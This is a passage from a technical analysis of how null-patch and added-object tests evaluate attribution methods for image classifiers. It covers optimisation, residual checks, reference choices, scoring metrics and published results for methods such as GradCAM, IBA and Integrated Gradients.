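During optimisation, Khakzar and colleagues place the patch in different locations so that it works on average across positions and the results do not depend on where it is. The method is similar to making an adversarial patch, a sticker-like image that pushes a classifier towards a chosen class in many different pictures, which they mention as another tool they use.

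This requirement is demanding. A 50 by 50 patch can occupy 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions in a 224 by 224 picture. Each position adds two squared terms, giving 61,250 conditions on only 7,500 pixel values. Counting dimensions suggested that null patches are plentiful for one position, but it does not guarantee that any patch is null at all of them.

The optimisation depends on the network responding in much the same way wherever the patch appears. Convolutional networks largely do this because they apply the same filters everywhere, but not exactly, because they skip positions between layers and treat the image's borders differently. A patch optimised over many positions will probably have a somewhat larger effect at any one of them than a patch made for that position alone.

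### Balancing the terms

Raising class b's logit can conflict with keeping class a's logit unchanged. Suppose that, near the solution, class b's logit rises by k for every unit by which the null patch changes class a's logit. If e is the change in class a's logit, the loss contains −ke from the rise in class b's logit and e² from the squared penalty on changing class a's. The sum −ke + e² is lowest at e = k/2, so with k = 1 the optimiser would leave an unwanted change of 0.5 in class a's logit.

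Multiplying the squared term by a weight w reduces this to k/(2w), so a weight of 10 would reduce the change to 0.05. A fixed target for b also helps, because raising b past the target no longer improves the objective. In principle, the optimiser could find a direction that raises b without changing a, which would make k zero, but the decoder and the random placement limit its freedom to do so.

Khakzar and colleagues adjust the weights automatically during the run with a technique from multitask learning that they call focal loss. It calculates a "key" between 0 and 1 for each term. For a squared term the key is

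tanh(|change in the logit| / smaller of the two logits in absolute value).

In the numerical example above, the null patch lowers the logit for class a from 9 to 8 beside the contributing patch, giving a key of tanh(1/8) ≈ 0.12. On plain noise, it raises the logit from 2 to 2.5, giving a key of tanh(0.5/2) ≈ 0.24. The smaller change has the larger key because the formula divides each change by the logit. If the logit on plain noise is close to zero, even a trivial change will bring the key close to 1.

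Each new weight is 0.1 times the current key plus 0.9 times the previous weight, which prevents sudden jumps. All weights start at 0.5, and after 22 steps this starting value accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

According to the appendix, each averaged key multiplies its term in the loss. This makes sense for the squared terms, since a patch with a larger unwanted effect receives a larger penalty. It is puzzling for the term that rewards activating a class, because its key is the softmax probability of that class, so the term would gain weight as the patch got better at activating it. Focal loss normally gives less weight to whatever is already going well. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the direction of this weight in the released code, or use one minus the probability.

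### The procedure step by step

With these aids in place, making one test image proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Take a trained classifier and freeze its weights. Choose class a, whose explanation is under test, and a different class b. Draw a random noise image.
2. Set up a decoder for each patch, with random weights and a random input.
3. Warm up by adjusting the decoders so that each patch activates its own class, without the squared terms.
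4. Place the two patches at new positions on the noise, where neither covers the other. Prepare versions with both patches, with each one alone and with neither.
5. Run the classifier on all four versions, record the logits for a and b, and calculate the losses and their weights.
6. Update the contributing patch's decoder to activate class a. Update the null patch's decoder to activate class b while keeping both squared terms small.
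7. At regular intervals, remove the patches and measure how much the logit for class a changes. Return to step 4 until the null patch's effect is below a set threshold.
8. Save the image that contains both patches.

The stopping rule in step 7 comes from the conference version, in which Khakzar and colleagues check the patches after every epoch. They made 1,000 images with randomly chosen classes, and removing patches still changed the output by about 7% on average. The paper and its appendix do not state the patch size, the number of steps, the decoder's architecture or the threshold. These choices affect how hard the problem is, since a larger patch has more free pixel values and a stricter threshold takes longer to reach.

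### How the optimisation fails

Khakzar and colleagues describe balancing the terms as the main difficulty, and they needed manual tuning as well as the automatic weights. Most failures produce a recognisable pattern in the logits.

| Failure | Sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The patch vanishes | All logits stay the same, but the patch looks like the background | Reward a larger change, or require the patch to activate class b |
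| Activating b dominates | Class b keeps rising while the effect on a settles above the threshold | Give the squared terms more weight, or set a fixed target for b |
| The squared terms dominate | Class a is steady, but b is no higher than on plain noise | Warm up for longer, or reduce the squared terms' weight |
| The contributing patch is too weak | Class a is about the same in all four versions | Optimise the contributing patch further before continuing |
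| The patch works in one position only | Class a changes when the patch moves by a few pixels | Vary the position at every step |
| The patch depends on invalid pixel values | The logits change after saving and reloading the image | Limit and round the values during optimisation |

A weak contributing patch is easy to overlook because the null patch can still pass both of its checks. If the classifier barely responds to anything placed on the noise, the null patch will also barely change the output for class a. The resulting image contains nothing that a good explanation should highlight, so it cannot show whether a method highlights the contributing patch over the null patch.

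A low total loss does not rule out any of these problems. Suppose each of the 7,500 values in the dog's region differs from the scene by 50. Then δ has length 50 × √7,500 ≈ 4,330, and the reward for size contributes about −43.3 to the loss. The total is −43.1 if the logits move by 0.2, and rises only to −38.3 if they move by 5, which would be a serious failure. A tester who watches only the total could mistake a bright, influential patch for a null one, so it is better to record each term separately.

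The dog patch should also be tested again if it is moved. Yang and Kim optimise δ for a particular scene and region, and their loss does not train it to work elsewhere. Because δ is a difference from the original pixels, adding it to another part of the landscape would not even produce the same dog.

### What each method offers

The dog is the better choice for testing explanations of ordinary pictures, whichever class they explain. Each step also takes fairly little compute, because the logits of the original scene never change and the network only has to process the scene with the dog.

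The method doesn't identify any feature known to contribute to the output. The network must have used something in the bamboo forest to recognise it, but the optimisation doesn't show which leaves or stems. A tester can see whether adding the dog changes an explanation, but can't check whether the explanation assigns the remaining credit to the right parts of the image.

The two patches on noise supply a known contributor and cover both coalitions. However, the picture is artificial, the guarantee holds for only one logit, and the optimisation is harder, with the classifier processing three patched pictures at each step.

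A tester could try to combine the methods by replacing the noise with a photograph. The equations would not change, but the photograph might contain evidence for class a that belongs to neither patch.

Holding all the logits fixed in the noise experiment would be harder. The null patch could no longer activate class b, because b's logit would also have to stay fixed. The optimiser could again reproduce the background, so the tester would need something like the reward for size used with the dog to keep the patch visible.

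## Checking that the output really ignores the patch

After optimisation, the null patch meets its conditions only approximately, and only on the pictures used in the loss. A low loss is good evidence that the output ignores the patch, but not a guarantee. The tester still has to measure the residual effect, which is the change in the logit that the optimised patch causes.

### What the published experiments report

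Yang and Kim report the residual for only one picture, a shift of 0.2 in the logits, or 0.6% of the logit vector's length. They say they verified that such a patch exists for any input, but they don't report the residuals for other pictures or the number of failed attempts.

The 0.6% is hard to interpret, because adding 10 to every logit would change the vector's length, and therefore the percentage, without changing any probability. The effect of a shift of 0.2 also depends on how close the classes are. If two classes were tied at a probability of 0.50, raising one logit by 0.14 and lowering the other by 0.14 would raise the first class's probability to 0.57. If the first class already had a probability of 0.999, the same shift would leave it at 0.999. It would be better to compare the shift with the one the dog caused before optimisation. If the original dog moved the logits by 10, the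 optimiser removed 98% of its effect, but if it moved them by 0.3, the optimiser removed only a third.

Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework "guarantees that the null feature is not contributing". Khakzar's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (2023), also uses the word "guaranteed". But the average change of about 7% in the conference version suggests that the optimiser aims for this without fully achieving it. Individual patches may also differ widely from the average, which would be 7% if the output changed by 2% for 900 of the 1,000 pictures and by 52% for the other 100. The appendices to the paper and the thesis contain more example pictures and the formulas for the loss weights, but no residuals for individual patches.

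### A worked example

Suppose the logit for class a is 0 on the noise reference, 12 with the contributing patch, −0.1 with the null patch and 12.3 with both. The null patch has a residual effect of 12.3 − 12 = 0.3 with the contributing patch present and −0.1 − 0 = −0.1 on plain noise. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, 0.1. The contributing patch adds 12 on plain noise and 12.3 − (−0.1) = 12.4 with the null patch present, so its Shapley value is 12.2.

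The two values add up to 12.3, the total change in the logit. A map that reproduced them exactly would give the null patch 0.1/12.3, or about 0.8% of the attribution. A scoring rule that counted any nonzero attribution to the null patch as an error would therefore penalise this map even though it is correct.

The average of 0.1 is only a third of the larger residual because the two residuals have opposite signs and partly cancel. Residuals of 3 and −3 would average to zero, although the patch clearly affects the output. The tester should therefore report the residual that is largest in size, here 0.3, as well as the average. The largest residual also limits how much credit a method can correctly give the patch, since no weighted average of the residuals can be larger in size. A method that measures only the effect of removing each patch from the complete picture gets 0.3 and 12.4, so it is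 also correct when it gives the null patch 2.4% of the credit.

### The checks, in order

It makes sense to start with the checks that can disqualify a patch, since the others mostly limit what the tester can use it for.

The tester should run the network on the saved image that the attribution methods will receive, which contains both patches, and on versions with each patch alone and with neither. The network must be in evaluation mode, because some layers otherwise behave randomly or depend on the other images in the batch. If adding the supposedly null patch changes the output substantially, either with or without the other patch present, the patch is not a null player and a map that highlights it may be right, so the tester should reject the patch. For the dog, the tester can also mask random parts of the landscape and compare the logits with and without the dog each time.

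The output may ignore a patch only because of details in the noise image used to optimise it. To check for this, the tester draws 50 new noise images and measures both residuals on each. The pictures with and without the patch must share the same noise, or the residual will include differences between noise images. If no image gives a residual above the limit, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such images would. A patch that fails can still be used to test a saliency method that takes the original noise image as its reference, but not one that draws its own noise.

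To check other positions, the tester can move the patch in steps of 29 pixels. For a 50 by 50 patch, this gives a grid of 49 positions, minus any that overlap the contributing patch. Steps of 32 would be a poor choice for a ResNet, which shrinks the picture by a factor of 32, because the patch would always line up with the network's coarse grid in the same way. If the output responds to the patch at other positions, the test at the saved position is still valid, but the tester can't move the patch or reuse it in another layout.

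**Other replacement values.** The test can be repeated with the patch's area filled with black, the mean colour of the training pictures or a blurred copy of the patch. Suppose the contributing patch is present and the logit is 12.3 with the null patch beside it, 12 with noise in its place and 11.2 with a black square. Replacing the null patch with black lowers the logit by 1.1, but replacing noise with black lowers it by 0.8, so most of the drop comes from the black square. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises the same concern about removal tests in general. The patch is still null relative to noise, but a method that replaces it with black could correctly credit it with 1.1.

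A patch can have no effect as a whole while its parts have large effects that cancel out, so the check should cover halves and quarters as well as the whole patch. Such a patch is null only as a unit, and a saliency map that marks its pixels may be correct. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that the number of features removed together strongly influences the result. Single pixels are too small for this check because, as Khakzar points out, removing one pixel from an object would not change an ideal classifier's score in any coalition, even though the object as a whole matters. Four quarters give 14 partial patches, or 28 runs across the two coalitions.

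The tester can compare the average size of the gradient inside the null patch with its average size in the contributing patch and in the same area of plain noise. A large gradient does not disqualify the null patch, since the output can be equal with and without it and still vary in between. But the Gradient method will then mark the patch, correctly, because small changes to it do change the output. To see how the output varies in between, the tester can fade both patches in from the noise together, which is the path Integrated Gradients follows when the noise is its reference, and then fade in the contributing patch alone. If the two series of logits differ greatly, the null patch affects the output along that path.

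### Which value should stand for "absent"

The fourth check can give different answers for different fills, so the tester needs a reason to choose one. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a network's output as a sum of patterns, each of which needs several features to be present together. A bird's head, for example, might need the forehead, eyes and beak. A good fill switches off every pattern that involves the masked feature and creates no new ones. Blurring the forehead may leave the head pattern partly active, and several black squares may form a line that the network responds to.

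They used a ratio, where lower is better, to measure the effects that remained or newly appeared after masking. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs.

| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the other pixels | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Values learned for the network | 0.22 | 0.12 |

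Black was the worst choice for the digits and the mean was the worst for the photographs, so neither is a safe default. The learned values did best, as expected, because Ren and colleagues designed the learning method to reduce these same effects.

Their algebraic example shows how the choice of reference can change Shapley values. Let f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with the input (3, 4). With the reference (2, 3), each variable has a Shapley value of ½. With the reference (1, 1), x₁ has a value of −1 and x₂ has a value of 0. But x₂ is not null with this second reference, because adding x₂ lowers the output by 3 when x₁ is absent and raises it by 3 when x₁ is present. A tester who changes the reference therefore has to measure each coalition again, since a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a variable is null.

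There are two reasons to replace a patch on noise with more of the same kind of noise. Ren and colleagues found that white noise triggered far fewer strong patterns than ordinary pictures did, and matching noise leaves no visible edge, whereas a black square adds four. Replacing the dog with the original landscape pixels also leaves no visible edge.

In work on medical images, by contrast, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that a reference should bring the class's logit close to neutral, be a plausible image and stay close to the picture being explained. They call the first condition basic missingness and all three together semantic missingness. To meet all three, they generate a healthy version of each patient's scan. On three medical datasets, Integrated Gradients maps computed with these references were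 more faithful than maps computed with black, blurred or noise references.

A null-patch test would not work with a reference that is too similar to the picture. If the reference were the closest picture without class a, it would lack the contributing patch but still contain the null patch. Integrated Gradients would then give the null patch exactly zero, whatever the network computed, because the patch's pixels would be the same in the picture and the reference. A partial version of this problem can arise by accident. Geiger and colleagues describe pressure recordings of the oesophagus in which low values are a sign of disease. An all-zero reference matches those values and suppresses their attribution. A black reference would do the same to dark pixels in a null patch, making the method look better than it is.

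The most defensible choice is to use the same reference to optimise the patch, to check it and, where possible, to compute the saliency map. This is not possible with information bottleneck attribution, because it adds noise to a hidden layer, and that noise does not correspond to any replacement of pixels.

### The same output by a different route

Even a patch that passes with every replacement value may change how the network computes its output. Suppose the logit for class a is the sum of two internal channels, which equal 12 and 0 when only the contributing patch is present. Adding the null patch changes them to 7 and 5.3. The logit is now 12.3, so the residual is still 0.3, but more than 40% of the logit comes from a channel that contributed nothing before.

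Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). They optimised attribution maps directly for the insertion score, which is the average probability of the class as a picture's pixels are revealed in order of attribution. On ResNet-50, their maps scored 0.849, while the best of 11 existing methods scored 0.566.

They then tested whether the high score depended on the network's original computation. Starting from the unaltered picture, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class's probability most, until the probability fell below half its original value. With those channels off, the optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, while the other maps kept 38% to 46%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. The same optimisation produced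 the requested class from an all-black picture in 97.1% of the ResNet-50 trials, so it could create evidence for a class without any picture content.

An optimiser that only has to keep a logit fixed has similar freedom, although Zhang and McMillan did not study null patches. A tester could adapt their method by finding the channels that support class a when only the contributing patch is present, switching those channels off and measuring the null patch's residual again. In the two-channel example, switching off the first channel leaves a logit of 0 without the null patch and 5.3 with it, so the residual grows from 0.3 to 5.3.

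Simply comparing the channels' activations is less useful because a null patch that activates class b must change some of them. Even the channel test has no established cutoff, and setting channels to zero may put the network in a state that no real picture produces.

A rerouted patch is still a null player because the axiom concerns only the output, so the patch can still be used to test methods designed to compute Shapley values. But GradCAM and information bottleneck attribution use values from inside the network, and they may mark the patch because it really changes those values. The tester should record the result of the channel test for each patch and score these methods separately on the patches that failed it.

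### Setting a threshold and counting the rejects

The tester should set the limit for the residual before looking at any attribution maps, to avoid discarding only the patches that make a favoured method look bad. The limit can suitably be set as a percentage of the contributing patch's effect, since the logit may be close to zero on plain noise. In the worked example, the largest residual is 0.3/12 = 2.5% of that effect, so the patch would pass with a limit of 3% but fail with a limit of 2%. For the dog, the limit can be a percentage of the unoptimised dog's effect.

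The smaller the errors the test is meant to detect, the stricter the limit should be. If the tester counts 10% of the attribution falling on the null patch as a mistake, a residual of 3% could account for only about a third of that attribution, while a residual of 8% could account for most of it. The 10% threshold in Yang and Kim's experiment doesn't help set this limit, because it applies to the change in attribution, not the change in the logits.

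A complete report might state that, of 1,000 optimised patches, 140 failed in one of the coalitions and 60 failed on fresh noise. For the remaining 800, it would give the median, 95th percentile and maximum of the largest residual. These checks need not be difficult to add to existing software. According to PyPI, the code for the dog experiment builds the patches with one script and computes the input independence rate with another, so a tester can inspect the patches in between.

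The number of rejected patches matters because the accepted ones may not be typical. A patch that strongly activates class b is often harder to keep from affecting class a, so a strict limit may leave mostly weak patches, which are less likely to receive attribution. Comparing the class b logits of accepted and rejected patches would show whether this happened. The tester can also score the attribution methods at two or three limits. If the methods' ranking changes with the limit, either the residual effects or the selection of patches is influencing the result.

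## Scoring attribution maps and what the published tests found

Once a patch has passed its checks, the tester runs each attribution method on the image and measures how much attribution the method assigns to the patch. Khakzar and colleagues compare the attribution on the null patch with that on the rest of the same map. Yang and Kim compare the map for the landscape with the dog to the map for the landscape without it.

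### The null feature metric

Khakzar and colleagues define the null feature metric as the attribution on the null patch relative to the total attribution, so lower scores are better. If a map has 60 units of attribution on the contributing patch, 20 on the null patch and 20 on the background, the null patch has 20/100 = 0.20 of the whole map's attribution. If the total covers only the two patches, its share is 20/80 = 0.25. Dividing the null patch's attribution by the contributing patch's gives 20/60 = 0.33.

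The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A map that gives every pixel the same score is useless, but a 50 by 50 patch covers only 5% of a 224 by 224 picture, so this uniform map scores 0.05 as a share of everything, much better than the map above. It scores 0.50 as a share of the two patches and 1.00 as a ratio, both much worse. A method can therefore improve its share of everything by spreading attribution over the background, even though the background is only noise.

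The printed formula matches none of these. With S_a for the map that explains class a and f_a for the contributing patch, it reads

(sum of S_a over f_a) / (sum of S_a).

The f_a in the numerator is almost certainly a misprint for the null patch. As printed, the formula gives the example map 0.60 and would give 1.00 to a perfect map, with all its attribution on the contributing patch, yet Khakzar and colleagues treat low scores as good.

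Even with the numerator corrected, it is unclear whether the denominator is the attribution on the contributing patch or the total over the whole map. DeepSHAP's published score of 1.03 is possible under either definition. If the denominator is the contributing patch, the null patch received slightly more attribution than the contributing patch. If it is the whole map, the map must contain negative values, because no part of a non-negative map can exceed the total. For example, 51.5 units on the null patch, 58.5 on the contributing patch and −60 on the background add up to 50, and 51.5/50 = 1.03.

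In the preprint, Khakzar and colleagues write that the metric considers only the features and not the background. In the conference version, they add that they use the background "only for scaling", but they don't explain how. Neither version makes the formula clear, so anyone comparing a new method with the published scores should take the calculation from the released code. The ratio seems the most likely reading, partly because of a pattern in the class tests described below.

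Each published score is also an average over many pictures, so a few extreme ratios can dominate it. If the null patch gets 0.6 times as much attribution as the contributing patch in nine pictures and 4.9 times as much in a tenth, the average ratio is 1.03, even though the contributing patch got more attribution in nine of the ten pictures. A median would be more informative, as would the percentage of pictures in which the null patch got more.

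### The input independence rate

Yang and Kim rescale each map to values between 0 and 1 and average it over the dog's region. Let g(x) be that average for the original landscape x, and g(x + δ) the average over the same region after adding the dog. A picture passes if

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| / g(x) < 0.10.

The input independence rate (IIR) is the percentage of pictures that pass, so higher is better. For example, a picture fails if the region's average attribution rises from 0.20 to 0.23, a 15% change, but would pass if it rose only to 0.21. The score includes only landscapes that the network classifies correctly, which keeps the network's mistakes out of it.

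Yang and Kim chose the 10% threshold by eye, because larger changes were clearly visible in some methods' maps. They note that the right value depends on the application and the people reading the maps. But a relative threshold doesn't track visibility very well. A rise from 0.010 to 0.012 fails even though nobody would notice it, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 passes.

The rule also counts decreases, so a region that drops from 0.20 to 0.17 fails just like one that rises to 0.23. Yang and Kim call the percentage of failures a false positive rate, but highlighting the dog's region less than before is not a false positive. It would be easy to count rises and falls separately.

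An appendix replaces the pass mark with the average relative change. On 100 pictures, the two measures ranked the methods in roughly the same order, though they could have disagreed. For example, a method whose maps always change by 11% has an IIR of zero and an average change of 11%. A method whose maps change by 9% for half the pictures and by 300% for the other half has an IIR of 50% and an average change of about 155%.

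IIR requires the attribution to stay the same, while the null feature metric requires it to be low. A method that gives the region 0.20 both before and after the dog appears passes the IIR test, even if 0.20 is high compared with the rest of the map. A method that gives the region 0.02 before and 0.03 after fails, although it hardly marks the dog. A method that returned the same heat map for every picture would have a perfect IIR of 100%. If that map were uniform, its null feature ratio would be 1.00, among the worst published scores.

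### Processing choices that change the scores

Many methods produce both positive and negative scores, and the tester has to decide how to handle the negative ones. For example, the positive scores in the null patch might sum to +30 and the negative scores to −28, while those in the contributing patch sum to +50 and −10.

| Treatment of negative values | Null patch | Contributing patch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
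| Keep the signs | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Use positive values only | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Take absolute values | 58 | 60 | 0.97 |

The same map could be one of the best or one of the worst, depending on how the score treats negative values. This is especially likely with null patches, because the effects of their pixels can cancel out. Keeping the signs makes sense if the patch counts as a single feature, as in the null player axiom. Using only positive values makes sense if the question is what a person sees on a heat map that shows only positive evidence. Yang and Kim use only positive values, while the definition of the null feature metric does not specify how to treat signs.

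Normalising a map to values between 0 and 1 makes every region's score depend on the map's highest value. For example, if the dog's region has an average raw attribution of 20 before the dog is added, and the map's maximum is 100, the normalised average is 0.20. If adding the dog lowers the maximum to 80 without changing the region's raw attribution, the normalised average rises to 0.25 and the picture fails. If the region's raw attribution instead rises to 30 and the maximum to 150, the normalised average stays at 0.20 and the picture passes. Yang and Kim cap each map at its 99th percentile before normalising, which reduces the influence of isolated high values.

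Rescaling a signed map causes a different problem. If the values run from −1 to 1, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 turns a score of zero into 0.5. A null patch that correctly scored zero would then average 0.5 per pixel, and a contributing patch that averaged 0.5 would average 0.75, so the null feature ratio would be 0.67 instead of zero.

A sum over a patch grows with the patch's area. If the null patch is twice as large as the contributing patch, a uniform map gives a ratio of 2.00, so the tester should use equal patches or divide by the number of pixels. IIR uses an average, but a small bright spot may have little effect on the average of a large region. Raising 100 pixels from 0.2 to 1.0 increases the average of a 2,500-pixel region by 16%, and the map fails. The same change increases the average of a 10,000-pixel region by 4%, and the map passes.

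GradCAM's maps are also coarse. At the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, GradCAM produces a 7 by 7 grid of values for a 224 by 224 picture, so each value covers 32 by 32 pixels. Attribution for a 50 by 50 contributing patch therefore spills over its edges, and some of it falls on any null patch close by. A wider gap between the patches would improve GradCAM's score without any change to the method. With IIR, coarseness probably helps, because a coarse map cannot trace the outline of the dog.

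### Scores on two patches in noise

Khakzar and colleagues averaged the null feature metric over their 1,000 pictures for each of the nine methods. The last column of the table converts each score into the null patch's share of the two patches, assuming the score is a ratio and every picture had the average value.

| Method | Null feature metric | Null patch's share of the two patches, if a ratio |
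|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 4% |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 12% |
| Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) | 0.211 | 17% |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 35% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 41% |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 46% |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 50% |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 51% |

On this reading, FullGrad and DeepSHAP did not distinguish the two patches. That agrees with Khakzar and colleagues' interpretation that the four lowest-ranked methods may treat every feature in the picture as important.

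The patches have an average residual effect of about 7%, so an exact method could have a ratio of roughly 0.07. Extremal Perturbation is below that level and GradCAM is not far above it. The gap between them may therefore be only weak evidence of which is more accurate. The residual effect is much too small to explain a ratio of 0.45 or more, though a few badly optimised patches could still have raised some of the averages.

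The proposed reasons for the failures are mostly conjecture. Khakzar and colleagues suspect DeepSHAP's backward pass, since the other methods that use one also scored badly. For FullGrad, they suspect the gradients from early layers. They also cite earlier evidence that Guided Backpropagation largely reconstructs the picture instead of explaining the prediction. GradCAM's low resolution may explain why it still gives some attribution to the null patch. IBA and Extremal Perturbation both remove parts of the picture or of its internal representation, and null patches are also defined in terms of removal.

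Khakzar's thesis includes an earlier experiment that used a different kind of test, the insertion score, on 2,000 pictures with VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. IBA scored 0.713, GradCAM 0.703 and Extremal Perturbation 0.676, followed by Guided Backpropagation at 0.529, DeepSHAP at 0.430 and Integrated Gradients at 0.358. The same three methods lead in both tests, which is useful support, but the two experiments come from overlapping teams. IBA and Extremal Perturbation also already search for regions that preserve the prediction, which is close to what the insertion score measures.

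Other evaluations disagree, and Khakzar notes in the thesis's appendix that Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did well in an earlier pixel-removal test. FullGrad and GradCAM++ can also find important features, particularly if only one region of the picture strongly activates the network. A null patch that activates another class adds a second such region, which shows which methods highlight both.

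### The effect of the layer

GradCAM++ and IBA give sharper maps when applied to earlier layers. In a standard ResNet, the grid is 56 by 56 at layer 1, 28 by 28 at layer 2, 14 by 14 at layer 3 and 7 by 7 at layer 4. Khakzar and colleagues repeated the null-patch test at all four layers.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
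| GradCAM++ | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |

GradCAM++ puts much more attribution on the null patch at layers 1 to 3 than at layer 4. The maps from earlier layers are finer, so blurring cannot be the main reason. IBA also gets worse, but by less, and it scores best at layer 3. Khakzar and colleagues recommend using deep layers and conclude that the two methods comply with the axioms only at the final layer. The recommendation is reasonable, but "comply" is too generous for GradCAM++. Its final-layer score of 0.453 means that it still puts almost half as much attribution on the null patch as on the contributing patch.

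For IBA, an earlier paper reprinted in the thesis offers an explanation. The method estimates how much information each internal feature carries by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. This is a fair approximation in deep layers, but it overestimates the information in early layers. In a VGG-16 example where the relevant object was a broom, the first-layer map spread attribution almost evenly over the picture and gave less of it to the broom. The researchers developed InputIBA, which works at the pixel level, to avoid this problem, but it is not among the nine methods in the null-patch test.

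The layer results make the main table harder to interpret, because GradCAM used deep activations while Gradient used the pixels. A difference between their scores could therefore come from the method, the layer or both. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that GradCAM is not comparable with the methods that work on pixels. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) evaluates all methods at the same layers for this reason. A fairer null-patch test would do the same, for example by calculating Integrated Gradients at layer 4 as well as at the pixels.

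### Two patches for two classes

An attribution method can avoid null patches and still fail to explain the intended class. Khakzar and colleagues therefore made patches in other combinations and scored the same nine methods on them.

| Method | Two patches, two classes (lower is better) | One patch, two classes (lower is better) | Two redundant patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
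| GradCAM | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.469 | 0.845 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 0.931 | 0.951 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

In the test with two patches and two classes, one patch activates class a and the other class b. A good method should mark the first patch when explaining a and the second when explaining b. With S_a and S_b for the two maps, the score is

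(sum of min(S_a, S_b) over both patches) / (sum of S_a over patch a + sum of S_b over patch b),

where the minimum applies pixel by pixel. Identical maps score 1, and maps that switch completely from one patch to the other score 0. If each map gives 60 units to the correct patch and 20 to the other, spread evenly, the score is (20 + 20)/(60 + 60) = 0.33.

This is the same number that the ratio version of the null feature metric gave for 60 and 20 units, and in general the two scores should roughly agree for smooth maps, which they do. Extremal Perturbation scores 0.047 on the null feature metric and 0.039 here, IBA 0.211 and 0.191, GradCAM++ 0.452 and 0.469, and FullGrad 1.00 and 0.931. If the null feature metric were a share of the two patches' total, GradCAM++'s score of 0.469 here would correspond to about 0.32, not 0.452. This favours the ratio version but doesn't prove it, because the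 patches in the two tests satisfy slightly different conditions.

Methods with noisy maps, by contrast, score much better here than on the null feature metric. Gradient's score drops from 0.835 to 0.469 and DeepSHAP's from 1.03 to 0.507. The pixel-by-pixel minimum could explain much of this. Suppose a patch has two pixels, with scores of 1 and 3 for class a and 3 and 1 for class b. The patch receives a total of 4 for each class, so the method has not distinguished the classes, but the minimum is only 1 + 1 = 2. If the same happens in both patches, the score is 0.5. Khakzar criticises an earlier test for counting such a "mere shift in noise" as sensitivity to the class, but this score appears to have the same weakness.

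### One patch for two classes

The next test uses a single patch that raises the logit for class a but leaves the logit for class b at its value on plain noise. The method explains both logits, and its explanation of b should not mark the patch, even though nothing else in the picture stands out.

For each map, Khakzar and colleagues calculate how much more attribution a pixel receives inside the patch than outside it:

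(average inside − average outside) / average outside.

Khakzar and colleagues averaged the values over the patch, which solved the problem of shifting noise, and then correlated the values for a with those for b. The correlation was 0.050 for GradCAM, 0.295 for IBA, and at least 0.684 for every other method. They also looked at the maps and found that GradCAM highlighted other parts of the picture when explaining b.

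Extremal Perturbation does very well with two patches but poorly with one, scoring 0.759. The search can find a patch that supports class b when there is one, but otherwise it tends to select the only strong feature available, even though that feature belongs to class a. Khakzar and colleagues think this may happen with all removal-based methods. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know why a network gave a class a low score, because the map may show the evidence for a different class.

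The correlation does not measure how much attribution the patch receives for each class. If the excess attribution in three pictures is 2, 4 and 6 for class a, and 1, 2 and 3 for class b, the correlation is exactly 1, although the method always gives the patch half as much for b. A method could also mark the patch strongly for b and have a correlation near zero, if the amounts for the two classes were unrelated. Reporting the average attribution for b alongside the correlation would distinguish these cases.

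In this test, where a lower correlation is better, both IBA and GradCAM++ do better at layer 3 than at layer 4. IBA has its lowest correlation, 0.158, at layer 3 and its highest, 0.295, at layer 4. GradCAM++ has 0.761 at layer 3 and 0.845 at layer 4. The advice to use the deepest layer therefore holds for GradCAM++ on the null feature metric but not in this test.

### Two redundant patches

In the last combination, two patches for the same class can substitute for each other. An even split of attribution between them seems fair, since they play the same role. Khakzar and colleagues measure this by correlating the total attribution on one patch with the total on the other across pictures.

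Extremal Perturbation has the lowest correlation, −0.680. One patch is enough to maintain the prediction, so its search usually selects only one. IBA sometimes highlights one patch more than the other for a similar reason. In the example maps, the other methods mostly mark both.

Guided Backpropagation has the best score, 0.703, but it also marks null patches and gives nearly the same explanation for different classes. It probably marks both redundant patches because it marks everything. Khakzar and colleagues warn that a good score on this test means little for a method that failed the others.

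The correlation is a weak measure of fairness. If a method gives the two patches totals of 50 and 10, then 100 and 20, then 150 and 30, the correlation is 1, even though the first patch always gets five times as much as the second. If it always splits 100 units almost evenly, such as 52 to 48, 48 to 52 and 51 to 49, the correlation is −1. GradCAM++'s correlation of −0.571 therefore does not show that it picks only one patch. The average size of the smaller share would measure fairness more directly.

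### Scores on the dog in a landscape

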